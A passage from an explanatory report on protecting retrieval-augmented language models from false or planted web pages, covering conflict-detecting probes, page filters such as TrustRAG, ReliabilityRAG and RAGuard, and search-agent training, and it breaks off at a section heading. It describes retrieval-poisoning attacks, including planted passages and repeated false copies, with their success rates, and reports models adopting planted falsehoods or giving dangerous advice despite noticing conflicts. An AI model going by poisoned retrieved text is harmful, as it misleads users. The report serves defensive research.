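A filter that adjusts attention heads would need testing on several kinds of text, including harmless pages, with all its changes active at once. It would also have to distinguish between sources, because turning down a context head for all of them also weakens copying from vetted documents and correct pages. JuICE avoids some of the interference between heads, but its second run adds time and memory. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is a drawback where efficiency matters.

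Researchers have to choose the layer separately for each model. Lou and colleagues' method selected layer 10 in Llama, 16 in Gemma and Mistral, and 21 in Qwen, while Farahani and colleagues restored memory best at around layers 3 to 6 in their smaller models. The layer where an intervention works best may not be the one where the disagreement is normally settled.

Hiding particular words from later tokens is more selective, because the heads can still attend to everything else. Altering cache entries can do this for chosen parts of a page. But in Jin and colleagues' experiment, hiding "Rome" helped the model answer Paris, while hiding "France" in the same sentence made it less likely to do so. A filter that removes a whole false passage may therefore also remove words that help the model recall the right answer, although the question usually contains some of them.

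## Can a conflict be detected before the answer is written?

Lou and colleagues' tests showed that steering every answer towards the model's memory can spoil correct answers that no bad page has influenced. A detector that responded only when a page contradicted the model would let the software leave the other answers alone. Researchers have built some detectors that read the model's hidden states and others that only compare texts.

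### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. To build one that detects conflicts, researchers collect statements that agree with what the model knows, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and statements that contradict it, such as "The capital of France is Rome". They run each statement through the model without changing its weights and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each hidden state is a list *h* of 4,096 numbers. They label each list *y* = 1 for a conflict or *y* = 0 for agreement.

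The probe converts each list into a probability of conflict:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The vector *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The probability *p* is 0.5 when *w*·*h* + *b* is 0, about 0.88 when it is 2, and about 0.12 when it is −2. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the sum of −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) over all the examples, which penalises the probe most when it gives a high probability to the wrong group. The boundary *w*·*h* + *b* = 0 is a flat surface in the space of hidden states. If such a surface separates the two groups, researchers call them linearly separable.

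The researchers then choose a threshold, often 0.5, above which the probe's output counts as a conflict, and test the probe on new statements. Some of these should come from a different dataset, because a probe can do well on familiar material by detecting its style.

Suppose a probe gives four conflicting statements scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and six agreeing statements scores of 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags five statements, three of which are real conflicts. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are right, is 3/5, or 60 percent. Its *recall*, the share of real conflicts that it flags, is 3/4, or 75 percent. A common measure called *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 67 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would give 100 percent precision but 50 percent recall, while lowering it to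 0.25 would give 100 percent recall but 57 percent precision.

The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen conflicting statement scores higher than a randomly chosen agreeing one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the conflicting statement scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

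Precision also depends on how common conflicts are. If a probe correctly classifies 87 percent of both conflicting and agreeing statements, 87 percent of its flags are right in a test with equal numbers of each. But if only 50 of 1,000 retrieved statements conflict with the model, the probe flags about 44 of those and about 124 harmless ones, so 26 percent of its flags are right. Live search may be closer to the second case, if conflicts are as rare there as Augenstein reports.

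### Probing for a contradiction with memory

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes ProbeRAG, a system that looks for retrieved statements that contradict a model's memory. GPT-4o first splits the retrieved text into sentences with one fact each, and a similarity search keeps the ten closest to the question. The model reads these sentences, and before it starts its answer, a probe classifies its hidden state for each one to detect a conflict.

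The probes' training pairs come from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing methods that edit facts inside a model. Each pair has a statement from before an edit, which should agree with what the model knows, and one from after it, which should conflict. The researchers trained each probe on 1,000 examples. The table shows the probes' accuracy, in percent, on MQuAKE examples not used in training and on three question-answering datasets with contradictory text.

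| Model | MQuAKE | FaithEval | ConFiQA | SQuAD version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97.3 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.5 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 79.6 |
| Mistral 0.3 | 98.4 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 82.6 |

The probe's accuracy fell by 10 to 17 points on the other collections, so what it learned carries over to new material, but less reliably than the MQuAKE figures suggest.

The paper also claims that agreeing and conflicting statements are linearly separable, but the evidence for this is weaker. It rests on a plot that reduces the hidden states to two dimensions with t-SNE, which can make groups look more distinct than they are. The probe is a nonlinear network with three layers, so its accuracy doesn't show that a linear probe would do as well. In the same plot, adding irrelevant passages blurred the difference between the groups, which is why ProbeRAG discards irrelevant sentences first.

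ProbeRAG uses the detected conflicts to make the model follow the retrieved text. It puts markers around each flagged sentence and trains the model to attend more to marked text. In the ConFiQA test, the passages contain altered facts, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the passage. On the simplest questions, Llama's score rose from 49.0 to 91.7 percent. One FaithEval question asks what will most likely result from testing building designs under earthquake conditions. The accompanying text claims that the main benefit is faster construction. The probe flagged the claim, and the model answered that buildings would be built faster, which counted as correct.

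If the text came from an unvetted website, the same score would measure distortion. The software could also respond to a flag by doing the opposite and hiding the sentence, but the paper doesn't test this.

Much of the improvement on ConFiQA came from the extra training alone. Llama reached 86.4 percent when the researchers trained it on the same data without marking conflicts. The probe made a larger difference on FaithEval, raising the score from 47.6 to 64.4 percent. A probe that guessed at random brought no improvement there, so the gain depended on finding the right sentences.

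### Where the signal appears

A search usually returns several pages, so a detector may also need to identify contradictions between them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to detect contradictions within the input. They paired each conflicting example with a consistent version that kept the question but removed some of the evidence, such as the false statements in a misinformation example.

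Yang and colleagues found that the AUC for detecting a conflict exceeded 0.85 in the middle and late layers for most of the six types they studied. Conflicts between statements from different times, and between documents about different people with the same name, became easy to detect in early layers. Misinformation and contradictions between chains of reasoning became detectable in later layers, perhaps because recognising them takes more processing. The order was similar in a second model, GPT-OSS-20B.

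The probes did much worse when the disagreement was implicit. In one collection, the texts openly supported or opposed the same claim, and the AUC was high throughout the model. In another, news articles described the same event with different facts and emphasis but did not directly contradict each other, and the AUC stayed close to chance. This kind of detector could therefore miss a slanted page that leaves out an important fact.

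The consistent versions are usually shorter because they contain only part of the evidence, so the probes may have partly detected length. Length is unlikely to explain everything, since Yang and colleagues also shortened the news examples on which the probes failed. Padding the consistent versions with more agreeing text would show how much length contributes.

### Did the answer come from memory or from the page?

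In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe to identify the source of an answer, either the model's memory or the text it was given, whether or not the two conflict. For training data, they took Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could recall a name from each passage without reading the passage. If it could, they removed the name, so the model had to complete a sentence about it from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. Only one source contained the answer in each case, so they knew the correct label.

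The main version of the probe learns a weight α for each layer and combines the hidden states before classifying them:

*h̄* = Σℓ αℓ*h*ℓ, and *p* = σ(*w*·*h̄* + *b*),

where *p* is the probability that the answer came from memory. Combining the layers raised the average F1 from about 84 percent with the last layer alone to about 92 percent. These figures use the hidden state at the first token of the answer. Waiting until the model had written the whole name raised F1 to between 94 and 96 percent. This probe therefore gives its result shortly after the answer begins, though software could still stop the model and start again.

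Some of the score could come from the wording of the passages, because classifiers that saw only the text reached F1 scores of 65 to 68 percent. Brink and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by pairing questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant paragraphs. The probe still attributed 92 percent of answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting that a paragraph was present. In a harder test, they put the right answer in a paragraph about something else. The linear probe's score fell to 72 percent, and the score of a probe with an extra layer fell to 54 percent, little better than guessing. ProbeRAG also uses a multi-layer probe, though for a different task, and might benefit from a similar check.

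The test most relevant to search uses text that contradicts the model's memory. On this test, the probe's F1 was 77 to 81 percent across three models. That was higher than the 64 to 76 percent scored by an earlier probe from Tighidet and colleagues, even though the earlier probe had been trained on conflicts. But it was well below the 92 percent on passages where only one source had the answer.

Models made more errors when they used the wrong source. When a model knew the answer and the paragraph was irrelevant, taking the answer from the paragraph raised the error rate by up to about 70 percent. When only the paragraph contained the answer, relying on memory raised it by about 30 percent. But when both sources contained the answer, the probe attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the text, so software that rejected every answer taken from a page would reject many correct ones.

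### Detectors that read only text

Software can compare retrieved pages even without access to a model's hidden states. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that checks every pair of documents, so five documents require ten checks. A small language model converts each document, together with the question, into a list of 384 numbers. For each pair, a classifier takes as input both lists, along with the absolute differences and the products of their corresponding entries. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.7, GPT-4o-mini judges the pair instead.

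The first stage settled 73 percent of pairs by itself. The combined system was 90.8 percent accurate and cost 38 percent as much as having the language model judge every pair, which was 95.1 percent accurate. On questions into which GPT-4o had inserted conflicts, the combined system's F1 was 88.7 percent, with a precision of 92.1 percent and a recall of 85.6 percent, meaning it missed about one in seven conflicting pairs. F1 fell to 83.4 percent on ambiguous questions whose documents naturally gave different answers.

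Comparing pages with each other can't show that they all contradict the model. ConflictRAG checks for this separately by having the model answer once without the documents and once with them, then comparing the answers. The check was right on 81 percent of 100 examples. When the answers differ, the system uses the one based on the documents. If the page is wrong and the model was right, ConflictRAG could therefore detect the conflict and still return the wrong answer.

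Even when a model correctly detects a disagreement, the appropriate response can vary. In *Dragged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan and colleagues collected 458 search queries, each with about nine Google results, and had experts sort the queries into five types.

| Relationship between the results | Appropriate response | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Give the shared answer | 161 |
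| Complementary information | Combine the answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Present the different views | 115 |
| Outdated information | Prefer the newest information | 62 |
| Misinformation | Ignore the unreliable source | 5 |

Cattan and colleagues found that telling a model the correct type of conflict raised the share of suitable responses by about 24 percentage points. Identifying the type was harder, and the best model they tested got 65.3 percent right.

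*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* uses the same queries to test 11 *decision models*, which read a text and return a probability for each of several fixed options instead of writing a reply. They identified the type of conflict correctly for 50.0 to 67.0 percent of the 406 test queries. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general language model, scored 70.0 percent, and always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35 percent. Most of the decision models took about half a second or less per query and cost well under a dollar per thousand queries. When Gemini handled only the quarter of queries that a decision model was least certain about, eight of the 11 systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from Gemini's, at roughly a third of its cost or less.

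These averages are weak evidence about misinformation, because the test contained only four examples of it. No decision model had an F1 above 12 percent on that type, and Gemini's was 25 percent. In a separate test with a planted false source, the decision models' first choices were less reliable than the language model's, though their probabilities still distinguished planted sources from clean ones. Publication dates had no measurable effect on the decision models, which is surprising because the task includes recognising outdated information. Detectors of this kind can help a system decide how to present a disagreement, but nobody has yet shown that they can find the occasional false page in ordinary search results.

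### Acting on a detected conflict

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states clearly distinguished most conflicting inputs from consistent ones, but the model answered only 27.5 percent of the misinformation questions and 19.5 percent of the time-related ones correctly. The researchers also found that models gave too much weight to the first piece of evidence. Steering Llama's hidden states towards using the evidence more evenly raised its accuracy on the time-related questions to 38.7 percent.

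ConflictRAG shows a similar difference between detecting a conflict and resolving it. On the questions with inserted conflicts, the full system answered 71.4 percent correctly. It answered 54.8 percent correctly without the detector, and 58.2 percent with the detector but without the step that decides how to resolve each conflict. Detection by itself therefore added only about three points.

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that notice a contradiction give safer advice. The researchers wrote six conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. Each has four turns: a general question, a more specific one, a request to reconcile the evidence, and a request for a recommendation. Every turn adds five retrieved documents to the input, and the earlier ones remain. The researchers made 30 percent of the document collection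 misleading and varied the turns in which the model could receive the misleading ones.

A model counted as acknowledging a conflict if its third reply contained certain words, such as "however" or "conflicting". A small language model then judged whether the final recommendation was dangerous. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Acknowledged a conflict | Same, ignoring "however" | Judged dangerous |
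|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 21 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44 | 22 | 55 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 11 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 4 | 18 |

The model that acknowledged conflicts most often also had the highest danger rate, but four models are too few to establish a pattern. Comparing replies from the same model is more informative. In all four models, replies that acknowledged a conflict were about as likely to make a dangerous recommendation as replies that didn't, with a difference of less than 10 percentage points.

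The automated judge's danger rates are much too high. On a sample of 194 replies, it called 41 percent dangerous, while people called 15 percent dangerous, largely because it mistook discussion of a risk for an endorsement of it. But the central result doesn't depend on the judge, because when people rated 450 pairs of replies, acknowledging a conflict still changed the chance of dangerous advice by no more than 2.2 percentage points in any of the four models.

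Prompting made the models acknowledge conflicts more often but didn't reliably make them safer. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it could express uncertainty raised its acknowledgement rate from 51 to 87 percent, and the share of its recommendations that people rated dangerous fell from 15 to 8 percent. The same instruction raised Llama's acknowledgement rate from 24 to 92 percent, but its danger rate, according to the automated judge, rose from 39 to 47 percent. In larger Qwen models, acknowledgement was associated with a higher danger rate. A typical bad reply mentioned the conflicting evidence and then gave the harmful recommendation anyway.

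Yu and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict a dangerous final recommendation from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states one turn earlier. It was right 64.5 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. They interpret this as a sign that the model has information about danger but doesn't use it. But the probe worked best at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so it may have detected the topic or wording of the input instead.

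The conversations are invented. The main results combine all four subjects, so they include no separate rate for medical advice. They also don't measure distortion, because they don't compare the recommendations with what the models would have advised unaided.

The findings apply most directly to systems that detect a conflict and leave the model to resolve it. Software can act on the documents instead. In Yu and colleagues' tests, prioritizing clean documents among those kept in the input lowered the automated danger rate by 17 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 percent for Llama-3-8B. But this requires a way to tell which documents are clean.

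### A conflict does not show which side is wrong

A perfect conflict probe would flag any page that contradicts the model, whether the page or the model is outdated, but the model's answer should change only if the page is current.

In MQuAKE's training pairs, the edited statement usually contradicts the model and is also false, so a probe can classify it correctly by detecting either property. The labels come from the dataset's edits, not from comparing the statements with each model's own answers. A better test would include true statements that contradict a model's mistakes and false statements that agree with them. A probe that flagged only the true statements would be detecting conflict with memory, while one that flagged only the false statements would be closer to a falsehood detector. A falsehood detector would be more useful for filtering but even harder to trust on subjects the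 model knows poorly.

The attribution probe is not enough either. It can show that a model took its answer from a page, but Brink and colleagues found many errors even when the model had used the appropriate source. Such errors can occur when a model misremembers a fact or accurately copies a page that is wrong.

In practice, designers set a rule for whether to trust the retrieved text or the model's memory. ProbeRAG favours the retrieved text, as ConflictRAG does when its answers with and without documents differ, while methods such as JuICE favour memory. When pages disagree on facts, ConflictRAG ranks them by authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with other sources. It chose the same source as human reviewers in 82.7 percent of 200 cases, compared with 78.3 percent when a language model chose directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency score could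 favour planted pages that agree with each other, but removing the score lowered accuracy by only 2.1 percent.

A filter for live search would need similar evidence about the page and an estimate of how reliable the model's memory is on the question. Always favoring memory could reduce accuracy, since in Kale's experiment search corrected far more of Haiku's answers than it made wrong.

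## How well does filtering pages before the model reads them work?

The simplest filter uses a second model to remove suspicious pages. In SafeSearch, this caught 44 percent of the planted pages. More elaborate methods compare pages with the model's memory or with each other, steer the search towards better sites, or change how the model treats what it finds. Nearly all of them work on text alone, so even customers of a closed commercial model can use most of them. To be worth using, a cache-level filter has to protect answers better than these methods do, or protect them equally well with fewer resources.

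### Comparing pages with the model's memory

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly a thousand questions, with and without ten passages from Google results. About 70 percent of the passages didn't contain the answer. On 19.2 percent of the questions, one of Claude's two answers was right and the other wrong. The answer given without the passages was right in 47.4 percent of these conflicts, so always trusting memory or always trusting the passages would have failed in about half of them.

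These figures also give a distortion rate. Multiplying the two percentages shows that 9.1 percent of all answers went from right to wrong. Claude had answered 54.5 percent correctly without retrieval, so it lost about one in six of its right answers, slightly more than Haiku lost in Kale's experiment. But it corrected only 22 percent of its wrong answers, while Haiku corrected 67 percent. Retrieval therefore raised Claude's accuracy by just one point, to 55.5 percent.

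Wang and colleagues propose a method called Astute RAG, which first asks the model to write a short passage from memory, or nothing if it has no reliable information. The software adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each with its origin. The model then groups passages that agree with each other, discards irrelevant ones, proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable answer.

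In one example, a model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage and one retrieved passage wrongly named Zachary Levi. Four other retrieved passages named Jason Lee, and the model chose him. Accurate pages can therefore correct a model's mistake, at least when several of them agree.

Astute RAG chose the right answer in about 80 percent of conflicts and raised Claude's overall accuracy to 61.7 percent. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers Claude mostly knew, ordinary retrieval lowered its accuracy from 82.0 to 76.7 percent, while Astute RAG raised it to 84.1. Mistral-Nemo, the weakest model, benefited less, scoring 51.3 percent with Astute RAG and 51.2 percent with a simpler method that switches between answering with and without retrieval.

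Wang and colleagues also tested Claude on questions for which all five supplied passages were unhelpful. Ordinary retrieval lowered its accuracy by more than 50 points, while Astute RAG kept it close to its accuracy without retrieval. This protection depends on the model remembering something relevant. In the main experiment, Claude wrote a passage from memory for about 69 percent of the questions. For the rest, it could only compare the retrieved passages with each other, so it would have had nothing from memory to check a plausible false page against.

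### When most of the pages are false

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison, but first runs a filter that takes less computation. The filter converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then divides the pages into two clusters. When an attacker generates several pages to support one false answer, those pages tend to resemble each other, so the system discards a cluster whose pages are unusually similar. It also measures how many words the pages share, to avoid discarding good pages that are in a cluster with a single bad one.

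In the second stage, the model writes down what it knows, groups the remaining pages by their claims, and decides whether to answer from its own knowledge or from the pages.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. The first number in each cell is the percentage of right answers, and the second is the attack success rate. The model read five pages per question. It answered 70 percent of the questions correctly when given no pages.

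| Method | No planted pages | One of five | Three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 71 | 26 / 73 | 3 / 97 | 2 / 98 |
| Astute RAG | 75 | 77 / 11 | 68 / 19 | 61 / 29 |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 65 | 43 / 50 | 56 / 3 | 67 / 6 |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 82 | 82 / 9 | 84 / 1 | 83 / 2 |

Clustering works poorly against a single planted page because there is no similar page to group it with, but it works much better against three. When there is only one planted page, the second stage therefore does most of the filtering.

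The 83 percent in the last column is hard to explain, because the model did 13 points better with only planted pages to read than with no pages at all. Writing down its knowledge before answering may have helped it remember, or the planted pages may have contained useful clues. Running the second stage without any pages would test the first explanation. Until somebody does that, we can't rule out that part of TrustRAG's advantage comes from better recall rather than better filtering.

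The comparison with Astute RAG is also less reliable on the other question sets. On MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, Astute RAG's published scores at all six levels of planting are identical to another method's scores on HotpotQA. One of the two sets of scores is probably a copying error.

Similarity between pages helps identify mass-produced attacks but is a poor guide to ordinary errors. When Zhou and colleagues varied the style and reasoning of the planted pages, TrustRAG still kept the success rate of attacks on a second model, Mistral-Nemo, below 10 percent. But language models wrote those pages to support a chosen answer. Independent websites that repeat an outdated figure might look no more alike than good pages do, while honest news reports based on the same press release might form a tight cluster. The tests also don't show how TrustRAG performs when the model's memory is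 wrong, because the scores don't separate questions the model could answer correctly on its own from those it couldn't.

### Letting the pages vote

A filter can also look for the answer that most pages support, without using the model's memory. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) does this by having the model answer the question from each page separately. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, choosing the set with higher-ranked pages if there is a tie. The main model writes its final answer from that set.

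In the paper's example, two of five pages are false. Pages 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do pages 1, 2 and 5, so the software keeps the first set because page 3 ranks above page 5. If there were only two pages and they disagreed, it would keep the higher-ranked one, even if that page were false.

This method depends less on how believable a falsehood is. A slightly wrong drug dose contradicts the correct one just as an absurd dose does, provided the smaller model detects the difference. An accurate page about a slightly different question can also lose the vote if it leads to a different answer. But a page that omits an important warning may pass the filter because it contradicts nothing.

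Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set will probably contain no planted pages, under certain conditions. The attacker may control at most a fifth of the *k* pages, and the contradiction checker's error rates must be below two limits. If *m* is the number of good pages, the checker may wrongly find a contradiction between two good pages with probability at most ε₁, and miss one between a good and a planted page with probability at most ε₂, where

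ε₁ < μ/*m* and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)*m* − 1) / ((1 + δ)*em*).

Here *e* is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. Raising μ allows more errors of the first kind but fewer of the second.

With ten pages, two of them planted, *m* is 8. If μ is close to ½ and δ is close to 0, the checker's false-alarm rate must be below about 6 percent, and it must miss fewer than about 14 percent of real contradictions. The checker that Shen and colleagues use classified 91 percent of pairs correctly on a standard test and 70 percent on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores cover three labels, so they can't be converted directly into the two error rates, but they make it doubtful that the checker would meet both limits against a careful attacker. The proof also applies only when the number of pages is "large enough", and ten may be too few.

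Under the guarantee, disagreement counts as a sign of attack, but honest pages often disagree too, as many did in Cattan and colleagues' search results. If seven old pages give last year's rule and three new ones give the current rule, the vote removes the correct pages. ConflictRAG is better suited to that case because it also uses a page's date and authority. Even with a perfect checker, Shen and colleagues' guarantee holds only if fewer than half the pages are bad, and a majority of false pages that agree will win the vote.

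### Removing one page at a time

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, test how much each page affects the answer. Their system first trains the search component to rank planted passages lower. The model then answers once with all the retrieved pages and again with each page left out. Every page gets the score

*A* = (1 − *s*) + 0.5 × max(0, Δ*H*),

where *s* is the similarity between the answers with and without the page, and Δ*H* is how much less uncertain the model becomes when the page is gone. In the main experiments, the system removes the page with the highest score.

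On Natural Questions, with 5 to 30 percent of the examples poisoned, this filter reduced the attack success rate to zero in every completed test. But the attacks were weak even without it. When 10 percent of the examples were poisoned, training the search component had already lowered the rate to 7.2 percent. With ordinary keyword search and no defence, the rate was zero when up to 20 percent were poisoned and 1.1 percent at 30 percent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their planted passages may be weaker than real attacks, and they haven't tested the filter against PoisonedRAG, the attack behind the TrustRAG results in the table above.

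The formula also has two predictable weaknesses. If two false pages support the same answer, removing either one leaves the other, so the answer may not change, and both pages would then get a low score. If only one page has the right answer, removing it may change the model's answer completely, which would give the good page a high score. The uncertainty term can't offset this because it is never negative. The experiments paired each affected question with a single planted passage, so they provide little evidence about how the formula handles several pages that agree.

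### Searching in better places

Search operators can exclude many bad pages before a filter checks them. For example, *site:* limits results to one website, *after:* excludes pages older than a given date, and a minus sign excludes a word. *Careful Queries, Credible Results* describes WebFilter, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to use these operators and to favour sites such as Wikipedia and government pages.

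Instructions alone rarely made models use the operators, so the researchers rewarded their use during training. A response in the right format earned up to 1 point: 0.4 if a larger model judged the answer correct, 0.2 if the operator had improved the search, and up to 0.4 for sharing words with the reference answer. If it earned none of these, it could still get 0.1 for trying an operator. Training raised the use of operators from 10 to 75 percent.

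The answers improved much less. Compared with DeepResearcher, a similar search agent trained without these rewards, WebFilter gained 0.4 to 1.2 points on four question sets. Each set had 512 questions, so the gains are about two to six more right answers per set, which could easily be chance. The main experiments also planted no false pages, so they show that a model can learn to restrict its searches, but not that this protects it from misinformation.

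Restricting a search to reliable sites could still help when voting fails, because the number of false pages elsewhere no longer matters. It can also correct a model whose knowledge is out of date. But someone has to choose the sites well, the sites have to cover the question, and the model will still read any plausible errors they contain.

### Telling the model which source to trust

The easiest defence is to change the instruction given to the model. Lai and Huang tested several instructions on 1,827 questions about events before the models' training ended. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the answer from a false passage, counting only questions it had answered correctly without a passage. The default prompt, as in the Becerra example, asked for the answer the model believed correct.

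| Model | Default prompt | Check the passage, but treat it as the main source | Warning, and own knowledge comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9 | 82.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 | 70.4 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 82.3 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.1 | 89.0 | 53.5 |

In this test, telling GPT-5.1 to check the passage made it adopt more false answers. Its share of right answers when the passage was true also fell, from 92.3 to 62.5 percent, mostly because it declined to answer.

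The instruction to prefer the passage seems to cause the extra false answers. On 902 questions about later events, giving o4-mini this instruction without asking it to check anything raised its rate of false answers from 82.3 to 97.3 percent. With the prompt that also asked for a check, the rate was 95.6 percent. The prompts differ in other wording too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either instruction.

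The warning in the last column lowered the rate of false answers in every model, but Llama and GPT-4.1-mini still followed the false passage about half the time. On the earlier events, the warning changed accuracy with true passages by less than one percentage point compared with the default prompt.

o4-mini had little relevant knowledge of the later events for the warning to protect. The warning reduced its rate of false answers only from 82.3 to 75.2 percent, and it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points when the passage was true.

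The warning could do more harm than measured when facts change, because it describes a passage that contradicts the model's knowledge as probably wrong. A model that remembers Argentina as world champions would have an explicit reason to reject an accurate report of Spain's victory. Most of Lai and Huang's later questions are about new events, on which models had few answers of their own, so they don't test this case well. Each prompt also contained just one passage with no named source, which is simpler than a page of search results.

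### Training search agents to look past repetition

A filter can remove false pages but can't supply a good page that the search didn't find. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) show how much this matters for search agents, which are models that decide what to look up and when to stop. They added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the correct evidence in place. Each of their 1,114 questions required several steps, such as identifying a person and then finding that person's birthplace. Agents could search up to four times and saw three passages per search.

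Across four agents, one false copy changed between 29 and 48 percent of previously correct answers to the false answer, and eight copies changed between 58 and 66 percent. A model with 32 billion parameters resisted eight copies no better than a model with 7 billion.

The false copies worked mainly by crowding out the correct passage. On questions an agent had previously answered correctly, it found this passage 53 to 72 percent of the time with one false copy and 20 to 31 percent of the time with eight. With eight copies, the agent followed them on 25 to 34 percent of questions when it found the correct passage, about as often as with one copy, and on 70 to 85 percent when it didn't. Some of this difference may arise because the correct passage is easier to find on easier questions.

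EchoSpec trains an agent to keep searching. It first learns from example searches that get past the false copies by looking up the intermediate person or place. A second round of training rewards its behaviour:

- 1 point for a right answer after finding the correct passage, or for abstaining when the evidence is missing
- 0.25 for a right answer without finding the passage
- 0 for abstaining when the question has an answer
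- −0.1 for a wrong answer

The penalty in the last line sets how cautious the agent should be. Suppose the agent has found the correct passage and its answer has probability *p* of being right. With a penalty of λ, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*)λ on average, and abstaining scores 0. Answering is therefore the better choice whenever *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 0.1, this threshold is only 9 percent, so the agent still has good reason to guess. A penalty of 1 would raise it to 50 percent.

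The training also includes true claims repeated in the same wording as the false ones, so that the agent doesn't learn to reject claims by their style. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages. The first two columns show how often previously correct answers changed to the false one.

| Method | One false copy | Eight false copies | Found the correct passage, eight copies | Right answers, eight copies |
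|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.9 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Cautionary prompt | 42.1 | 61.0 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| TrustRAG | 35.4 | 22.8 | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| EchoSpec | 14.3 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 13.8 | 12.8 | 29.4 | 19.0 |

When the agent saw eight copies of a falsehood, TrustRAG was better than EchoSpec at stopping it from adopting the falsehood, but the agent gave far fewer right answers with TrustRAG. Even after the filter removed the copies, the agent often lacked the passage it needed. Combining the two methods gave the best result.

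The totals are low partly because the questions were hard. The four agents in the first comparison answered only 17 to 26 percent correctly before the researchers added any false copies. The difficulty may also explain why the cautionary prompt failed here, since a prompt can't make a small model rely on an answer it can't recall. Lai and Huang's warning had worked on facts the models had already learned.

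EchoSpec still did not abstain reliably. It declined to answer 37.6 percent of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8 percent when it was present. Yang and colleagues tested it on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, not on the live web, where rankings change and sites compete to appear first.

### What the protection costs

The table compares the number of model calls needed to answer one question from ten retrieved pages. Ordinary retrieval uses one.

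| Method | Model calls | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction | 1 | Almost none |
| Astute RAG | 2 by default | A short extra passage |
| TrustRAG | 3 | Clustering the pages |
| ReliabilityRAG | 11 | 45 comparisons by a smaller model |
| RAGuard | 11 | Training the search component |

Wang and colleagues put Astute RAG's overhead at under 5 percent, which must refer to the amount of text processed, since the number of calls at least doubles. Zhou and colleagues counted three calls and found that Astute RAG took 1.7 to 2.0 times as long as ordinary retrieval. TrustRAG took 2.1 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary retrieval, and RobustRAG, an earlier method that also answers from each page separately, took 11 to 12 times as long.

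The separate answers in ReliabilityRAG and RAGuard don't depend on each other, so a company with enough hardware can generate them at the same time. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the extra computing. WebFilter and EchoSpec need no separate filtering calls, but someone has to train the model first, which customers of a closed model usually can't do.

Much of the extra work in RAGuard is rereading the same pages. With five pages, the model reads each one five times, once with all the others and four more times as the software leaves out each of the others in turn. The KV cache already holds the result of the first reading.

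## How does filtering at the cache work, and what has it achieved?

Software with access to the KV cache could let the model read every page once, then test the pages by hiding each one's entries in turn, whereas RAGuard rereads the pages for each test. The software could also hide a page permanently after finding a reason to distrust it. No published system appears to do this with live web results to protect trusted knowledge. The closest work is on removing a passage after a model has read it, updating an old fact, or reusing stored caches to save computing time. A related defence, CachePrune, which *CounterSteer* (2026) uses as a comparison, deals with instructions planted in a model's input rather than false statements.

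### Marking, scoring and hiding sources

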